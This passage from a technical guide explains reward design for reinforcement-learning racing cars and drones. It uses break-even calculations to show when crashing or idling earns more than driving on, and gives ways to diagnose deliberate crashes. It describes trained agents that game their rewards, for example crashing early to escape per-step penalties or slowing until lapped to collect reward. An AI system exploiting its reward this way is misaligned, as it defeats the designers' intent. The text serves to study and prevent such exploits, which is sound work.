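Finishing is by far the best choice in every row. On a track with 250 tiles, each tile earns the car 4 points, as much as it loses in 40 frames. A car that took 40 frames per tile would still break even, though its lap would take 10,000 frames.

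The other two columns matter for an agent that cannot yet collect tiles. By the break-even formula, the penalty of 100 is large enough if 0.1/(1 − γ) is at most 100, which means γ is at most 0.999. Above that, driving off the field is better than standing still forever. If the penalty were only 5, driving off would already be better at γ = 0.99, with a return of −8.2 compared with −10 for standing still.

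A good driver can face the same choice after missing a tile. CarRacing has a setting that should count a lap as complete at 95 percent of the tiles, but the Farama Foundation notes that this check does not currently trigger. A car that cuts a corner and misses one tile therefore has to go back for it. Once the car has visited all the others, the only reward left is for that tile, and it loses 0.1 per frame until it gets there.

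### Wall penalties in Gran Turismo

A progress reward can still teach a car to hit walls if hitting them is faster than braking. Fuchs and colleagues first trained their car in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport with no penalty for touching a wall. The car ground along the walls in sharp corners instead of braking. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for contact, the car either ignored it or, depending on the penalty's size, braked to a standstill to avoid any risk of contact.

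They then made the penalty depend on speed. On every step in contact with a wall, the reward is

r = progress − 0.0005 × speed²

The penalty is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so it quadruples when the speed doubles. If speed is in metres per second, the penalty is 0.05 per step at 10 metres per second and 1.25 at 50.

Some arithmetic shows why this gives a beginner less reason to stop. Suppose progress is in metres and the car touches a wall on 30 percent of its steps. With ten steps a second, it earns 0.1 × speed per step for progress. A fixed penalty of 10 costs it an average of 3 per step, so driving is better than standing still only above 30 metres per second. With the speed-dependent penalty, the average reward is

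0.1 × speed − 0.3 × 0.0005 × speed²

which is positive at any speed below 667 metres per second. At low speeds the penalty shrinks faster than the progress reward, so driving slowly is better than not driving at all.

With the same units, a car scraping along a wall at 50 metres per second earns 5 per step for progress and loses only 1.25 to the penalty, so it still gains reward overall. The penalty only has to make scraping round a corner worse than braking for it, and in the game hitting a wall also slows the car down.

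Fuchs and colleagues describe the failed versions in a few sentences and don't give the penalty sizes they tried or the number of training runs, so readers can't tell at what size a fixed penalty goes from too small to too large. With their final reward, the agent beat the fastest recorded human lap in all three combinations of car and track, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds.

Vasco and colleagues' later agent uses a wall penalty of

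10 × seconds of contact in this step × speed

and a penalty of the same form for time with at least three tyres off the course. Since time multiplied by speed is distance, the car loses 10 for every metre it travels along a wall and gains about 1 in progress, provided the units match. Unlike the earlier penalty, this makes any contact a net loss. But it shrinks only in proportion to speed, so slowing down doesn't help a car that touches walls for more than a tenth of the distance it drives. Such a car would do better to stand still.

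Their agent learned to race anyway. It started each episode at a random place on or near the track and at a random speed of up to 105 kilometres per hour, which probably gave it some experience of clean driving early on. In 500 test laps on each track, it beat the fastest human time on 94 percent of laps at Monza, 99.8 percent in Tokyo and 100 percent at Spa.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the automatically generated reward functions mostly contained the same kinds of terms as the hand-written one, namely progress, collisions, track violations and overtaking. This suggests that the combination isn't just one team's habit.

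### A comparison of rewards for small cars

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared several rewards on a simulated one-tenth-scale car. In every version, a crash gave −1, a completed lap gave +1, and either one ended the episode. The versions differed in the reward for all other steps:

- nothing
- a share of 0.5 for progress, measured along a reference line
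- speed along the line minus a small penalty for distance from it
- a penalty for steering

For the versions with a reference line, the researchers tried both the centre line and the path round the track with the least curvature. They tested each trained agent over 1,000 laps with random obstacles, and also on an empty track.

| Reward on ordinary steps | Lap time, empty track | Lap time, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
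|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, least-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and position, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and position, least-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

The car with no reward on ordinary steps was the slowest and one of the safest. Discounting explains this well, because with steps of 0.01 seconds and γ = 0.99, the algorithm's usual value, the +1 for finishing a ten-second lap is worth only 0.00004 at the start. The car therefore learns little except to avoid the −1 for crashing. With obstacles, the fastest car also crashed most often, in 5.7 percent of laps. Rewarding speed and position relative to the centre line gave the best compromise, with the second-fastest laps and almost no crashes.

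The version with the steering penalty is the only one that gives only negative rewards between the start and the finish, but the car did not learn to crash. The penalty is at most 0.01 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted total is at most 1, the same as the penalty for a crash, even if the car steers as hard as possible forever.

The comparison is weaker evidence about which kind of reward is best, because the rewards also differ in size. At γ = 0.99, continuing to drive is worth up to 4 with the speed reward but only about 0.05 with the progress reward. The experiment also can't show which rewards lead to an idle policy, because the network only adjusted the steering of an existing path follower and could not stop the car.

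### Racing systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly reward progress or speed, but they differ in how they treat crashes. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) adds a large bonus for completing a lap. *FAST* (2025) studies how to transfer driving skills between tracks. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones to race against each other. The table also includes Honda and colleagues' *ReBound*, described earlier, and both stages of Ilie and colleagues' training.

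| System | Reward for speed | Penalty for a crash or leaving the track | What ends or cuts short an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechmanowski and colleagues, car | 1 per metre of progress | 1 | Leaving the track; training runs of 1,024 steps (51 s) |
| Ilie and colleagues, racing | Progress | A one-off penalty | Leaving the track; time limit of 4,096 steps (41 s) |
| Ilie and colleagues, recovery from a skid | −0.01 per step, +100 for recovering | 50 | Recovering or leaving the lane; time limit of 2,048 steps (20 s) or 46 metres |
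| *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* | Progress, plus a lap bonus | A one-off penalty | Leaving the track, damage or too little progress |
| *FAST*, car | Speed | 1, times a weight | A crash or leaving the lanes; time limit of 150 s |
| Honda and colleagues, car | Speed | Proportional to speed before impact | A collision does not end the episode |
| Verraest and colleagues, drone | 5 per metre of progress, plus a bonus at each gate | None | Hitting a gate or the ground |
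| *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drones | Progress | Proportional to impact speed; for gates, to the squared distance from the centre | Any collision, except for 10 percent of contacts between drones |

Most of these systems end the episode when the car crashes or leaves the track. Honda and colleagues' car and the cars in Gran Turismo can reverse and drive on, so their episodes continue after contact. The multi-drone system continues the episode after a random tenth of contacts between drones, because real drones sometimes touch and keep flying.

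Verraest and colleagues left out the crash penalty because they found that it hindered learning and was redundant, since a crash already loses the drone its future reward. That loss is large. At 10 metres per second, the drone earns about 0.56 per step for progress, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a crash forfeits about 185 in future reward, not counting gate bonuses.

A crash penalty doesn't always prevent fast flight. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, used a crash weight of 10 for all six networks they took to a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi. Their drone won and also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The fastest network took about 16 seconds for two laps, while the most reliable took about 23 and completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. Since the crash weight was the same, the difference must come from other settings,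 such as the size of the simulated gates and how much the researchers varied the drone's physics during training. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) also uses a fixed crash penalty, of 4.

*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) makes the crash penalty inversely proportional to the square of the time survived, so a crash after one second has 100 times the penalty of a crash after ten. This discourages an immediate crash, but late in the lap the penalty almost disappears, and only the loss of future reward deters the agent from crashing. The agent also needs to know how much time has elapsed, because the penalty depends on it.

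### Keeping the car moving

A car rewarded for progress earns nothing by standing still, but early in training it may score even worse by driving, so many designers add a rule against idling. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) penalizes a car that stays below 0.05 metres per second for some time. It also clips each step's total reward to between −20 and 50, so raising the crash penalty far above 20 would have no further effect. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives drones a time limit for reaching each gate.

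Another option is to end the episode with an extra penalty when the car stops or drives too far off the track, as Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) do in simulation in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*. The penalty keeps an agent early in training from stopping just to avoid losing more reward.

*FAST* multiplies the whole reward by −1 when the car isn't progressing along the track. This punishes a car for driving fast in the wrong direction, but if the rule also applies on the step when the car crashes, it turns the crash penalty into a reward. Applying the −1 only to the speed term would avoid this.

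### A time penalty that works

Ilie and colleagues' recovery task shows that a time penalty can be safe. After training their car to race, they placed it in a skid and trained it to regain control quickly. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1, and even without discounting it reaches about 20 by the time limit. The penalty for leaving the lane is 50, so the car can't gain by leaving early to avoid the time penalty.

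In tests from 294 starting states, most of them more extreme than any in training, the trained car recovered from 109, compared with 38 for a standard path-following controller. When both recovered, the trained car took an average of 0.35 seconds and the standard controller took 0.79.

The time penalty probably contributed little to this speed. At γ = 0.99, delaying the reward of 100 by one step reduces its value by 1, while the time penalty for that step is only 0.01. When a large reward at the end of a task is only a short time away, discounting alone can give the agent a strong incentive to finish quickly.

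## Checking a reward function and a training run for deliberate crashes

A designer can find many of these faults before training by calculating the return of a few imagined runs. The designer is looking for deliberate crashes, which an agent learns because they bring a higher return than driving on.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions that other researchers published for self-driving cars between 2017 and 2020. They compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return, though almost anyone would prefer the parked car.

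The table shows five of the nine, without discounting. It adds the return for completing the drive.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| General driving in CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

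The paper reports a return of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula gives −2,342, which agrees with its later results. All the returns depend on assumed speeds and distances, but most of the gaps between them are too large for those assumptions to matter.

In the CARLA task, the car earns 1 per metre and loses 0.00002 for crashing, which it can earn by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It still has no reason to crash on purpose, because completing the drive earns twice as much. Failing this test means the penalty is too small to deter risky driving.

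To look for early crashes, a designer can also calculate the return for a car that crashes at once, before it has earned anything. With the roundabout reward, this car gets about −10, compared with −50 for standing still until time runs out. With the town-driving reward, it gets −50, compared with −3,711 for standing still. In both tasks, an agent that cannot yet drive would gain by crashing. It would gain nothing in the CARLA task, so a reward function can fail the original test and pass this one.

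Knox and colleagues left out discounting because they treat it as part of the training method, not the task. A designer should calculate returns with and without discounting, since finishing the one-minute lap has the higher return without it, but crashing has the higher return at γ = 0.99. The calculation requires the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all four thoroughly.

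### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

A real policy crashes on some drives and completes others. The indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p × G(complete) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and earns 1 for getting across. Solving for p gives

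p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving has the higher return as long as the car covers more than 0.11 kilometres per crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per crash. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than theirs. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, has its indifference point at about 1 kilometre per crash, which is 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

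If designers raise the collision penalty to a human standard, an agent early in training may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and so stop moving. In the intersection task, requiring 2,000 kilometres per crash would mean raising the penalty from 10 to about 180,000, while a successful crossing would still be worth only 1.8 more than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They argue that without this increase, a penalty chosen for an untrained agent becomes too small once the agent drives better. They did not test either remedy. In a task with a per-step time penalty c, the starting collision penalty would also have to stay above c/(1 − γ), or early training could teach the car to crash.

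### Scoring a longer list of runs

Comparing two runs gives a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score from −1 to 1. A person ranks several runs, the designer ranks them by return, and the score measures how well the rankings agree. If neither ranking contains ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

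For the one-minute lap, a person would rank finishing first, standing still second and crashing last. At γ = 0.99, the return is −9.999 for finishing, −10 for standing still and −5 for crashing. Ranking the outcomes by return matches the person's ranking on finishing versus standing still but differs on both pairs that include the crash, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose reward functions that produced good policies 41 percent more often when they had access to this score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a similar benefit when practitioners designed rewards for Lunar Lander, although the work remained laborious. Neither study looked for deliberate crashes, and a reward function that favors one could still score high. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so a reward function that misorders only one pair, ranking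 a crash above a finish, scores 0.96. A designer should therefore check each pair that includes a crash.

### A traffic simulation in which crashing saved reward

*Reward Redesign*, from the documentation of a traffic-simulation project, describes a fault that these checks would have caught. The agent controls one car on a ring road and must follow a human-driven vehicle that changes speed at random. At each step it receives penalties for speed errors, spacing errors and hard acceleration, so its reward is never above zero.

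At first, the simulator's safety system prevented most collisions. The agent learned to command acceleration constantly, and the simulator overrode 99.1 percent of its commands. When the developers switched the safety system off, the agent began colliding with other vehicles.

The documentation explains the collisions with arithmetic. The average reward was about −0.5 per step, and according to *Problem Formulation*, another page of the documentation, an episode lasted up to 5,000 steps. A full episode therefore returned about −2,500. A collision had a penalty of 1, so a crash at step 100 returned about −51, roughly 2,450 more than a full episode.

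That figure leaves out discounting. *Algorithms* lists the project's γ as 0.99. With that discount factor, driving on forever from step 100 is worth −50, so the agent avoids losing about 49 by crashing, still far more than the penalty.

*Reward Redesign* concludes that no fixed penalty could reliably solve the problem, because the right size depends on the episode length and the scale of the rewards. With discounting, however, a fixed penalty can be large enough for any episode length. The worst possible step gives a reward of about −8.76, so a penalty of 876 would make crashing worse than driving on in every state. That is over 17 times what a typical agent needs, and it could easily produce a car that avoids traffic altogether.

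The developers saw the agent collide and inferred that it was crashing deliberately. Their documentation doesn't record when it crashed with the safety system off. The only crash time in the project's log, *Lagrangian PPO Reward Tuning*, is about step 4,300, from a run with the safety system on. An agent crashing to avoid per-step penalties should do so much sooner.

The collisions may also have happened because the emergency brake engaged too late. The developers had added a brake that engaged when the gap fell below 2.5 metres, but at its braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, a car closing at 5 metres per second needs 4.2 metres to match the speed of the vehicle ahead. An unskilled agent would therefore have crashed even if it had nothing to gain. The agent did have an incentive to crash, but only the timing of the crashes could show whether it had learned to exploit that incentive.

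The redesign turned the cost J of each step into a reward between 0 and 1:

r = max(J_max − J, 0) / J_max

where J_max is the highest possible cost, 875.9 for four vehicles. A collision gives zero. A step that used to give −0.5 now gives 0.94, so crashing loses about 94 at γ = 0.99 instead of saving 49.

The lack of crashes can't be credited to the new reward alone. With that reward, the agent at first learned to do almost nothing. It followed the other vehicle without crashing only after the developers had also averaged the target speed over 20 seconds. A separate safety layer also limited the agent's acceleration, intervening on 2 to 16 percent of steps in the final version.

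The non-negative reward also allowed a new exploit. *Lagrangian PPO* describes a car that slowed down until the vehicle it was meant to follow had nearly lapped it. The car then had about the right gap to the next vehicle ahead and earned 0.76 per step for doing nothing. An added penalty for falling behind had not stopped this after 400,000 steps, so the developers made the safety layer force the car to speed up. They later added a collision penalty of 1.

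### What to record during training

A designer should record each episode's length, return and cause of ending separately. In the grid worlds that Jena and colleagues tested, short episodes looked like success until the researchers compared them with the success rate. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) distinguishes episodes that reach a faulty state from episodes with a low return. A deliberate crash reaches a faulty state with a relatively high return, so an alarm based only on low returns would miss it.

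The main warning sign is a return that rises while the episodes that end in crashes get shorter. Grouping episodes by how they ended distinguishes this from a car learning to finish faster, which also produces shorter episodes and higher returns. If crashes result from a lack of skill, they should come later in the episode as the agent improves. This test follows from the theory, and no experiment described here has measured how reliable it is.

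The designer should record both the discounted return from the start of the episode and the undiscounted total. In the one-minute lap at γ = 0.99, an agent that switches from finishing the lap to crashing immediately raises its discounted return from −10 to −5, while its total falls from +80 to −5. Someone watching only the total would think training had failed to optimise the reward. Both figures should be calculated from the rewards before any rescaling. *PPO Refactoring*, from the traffic project, notes that rescaling rewards during training turned returns of about −1,500 into about −25, which made runs impossible to compare.

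*TORCS Corkscrew Challenge* describes a car trained in the racing simulator TORCS that kept crashing at an S-curve 2,400 metres into the lap. The project's author concluded that the car crashed because it had earned about 2,000 points for speed before the curve and lost only 500 for the crash.

But the car keeps those 2,000 points whatever it does at the curve, so they are no reason to crash there. In the log, the car entered the curve at more than 180 kilometres per hour, hardly braked, and steered too late, which looks more like a lack of skill than a deliberate crash. The author then replaced the penalty of 500 with 200 plus a tenth of the distance covered, and increased the rewards for getting further. The car began to get through about 35 percent of the time. A larger penalty can't be the explanation, because the new penalty is only 440 at the curve.

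Next the car began to stop before difficult sections. If it stood still for three seconds, the episode ended with a penalty of 10, far less than for a crash. The author reports that 62 percent of episodes ended this way, although the published code calculates that share only for the episodes with the most slow driving. The arithmetic supports the author's explanation here, because a car that expects to crash loses 430 less by stopping first. Without a record of why each episode ended, these short episodes might have looked like early crashes.

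### Testing what would have happened without the crash

The critic's estimates can help explain a crash. If the crash penalty is 5 and the critic estimates a return of −10 for driving on, the policy will tend to crash. But an estimate taken just before impact is hard to interpret, because the critic predicts the return of the current policy. If that policy is about to hit the wall, a correct estimate will be close to −5 whether or not the crash is deliberate.

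The critic's estimate may also be wrong just before a crash. Honda and colleagues compared their critics' estimates with the actual returns from 3,456 simulated drives, grouped by the number of steps left before a collision. For the critic that treated collisions as terminations, the actual return dropped almost to zero just before impact, but the estimate fell much less sharply.

A better starting point is a second or two earlier, when the car could still have avoided the wall. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing an observed run with a version changed only as much as needed to remove the bad behaviour. In a simulator, a designer can restore the earlier state, let a simple, reliable controller steer away and drive on, and calculate the discounted return.

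If that return is lower than the return from crashing, the reward function favours the crash. If it is higher but the critic estimates a lower return for steering away than for crashing, the critic is wrong. If the critic's estimate is also higher for steering away, the policy probably lacks the skill to do it, or random exploration caused the crash. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns was useful in Honda and colleagues' experiment, but using the comparison to sort crashes by cause is an inference. A poor controller may also make driving on look worse than it is.

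### Repeating the run with one change

The next step is to retrain with a single change, using several random seeds. Each new run should start from an untrained network, because an agent that already crashes immediately may never see enough of the track to learn anything else.

| Change | Result | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to the reward at every step | Crashes become rare once the constant passes the calculated break-even | Deliberate crashes | Experiments confirm that constants change episode length; the diagnosis is an inference |
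| | Crashes continue | Lack of skill or a wrong critic | Inference |
| Raise the crash penalty above the break-even | Crashes become rare and the agent does the task | Deliberate crashes | Inference |
| | The agent stops moving | Moving is too risky at its present skill, so it adopts an idle policy | Reported in racing; the cause is an inference |
| | Crashes continue | Lack of skill or a wrong critic | Inference |
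| Lengthen a time limit that only resets the simulator | Crashing or idling changes markedly | Code that treats timeouts as terminations | Inference from the update formula |
| Test the agent beyond its training limit | It fails soon after the limit | It has learned to exploit the deadline, or lacks experience of later states | Tested on simulated robots |

In the one-minute lap at γ = 0.99, adding 0.05 to the reward at each step halves the loss from driving on forever from 10 to 5, which equals the loss from crashing. Deliberate crashes should therefore become rare if the added reward rises above 0.05 or, without it, if the crash penalty rises above 10. A gradual decline in crashes that begins well before these thresholds is weaker evidence that they were deliberate, because either change also makes an unskilled agent more careful.

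The constant works on the same principle as *DERAIL*'s paired tasks, which differ only in the sign of the reward. It helps diagnose deliberate crashes but may not fix them, because it also changes the value of finishing and of standing still.

In the earlier example of a car with a crash penalty of 7, the critic wrongly rated driving on above crashing because the code miscounted timeouts in 100-step episodes. In the time-limit test, lengthening the limit to 1,000 steps would raise the critic's estimate of the loss from driving on from 5 to 9.1, so the car would start to crash. With correct code, the limit doesn't affect this comparison. A change in behaviour is a reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove an error, because a longer limit also gives the agent more experience of later states. If the deadline is part of the task, lengthening it changes the best policy, so this test can't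 detect the bug.

Tests of the finished agent should report collisions together with distance or return, because collision rates alone can favor a car that stops over one that keeps driving. Honda and colleagues ended each test drive at the first collision or after 500 steps. On one simulated track, a controller without learning never collided because it stopped in front of walls, and its average return was only 7.6. Their trained car collided in 3 percent of drives but had an average return of 139.7.
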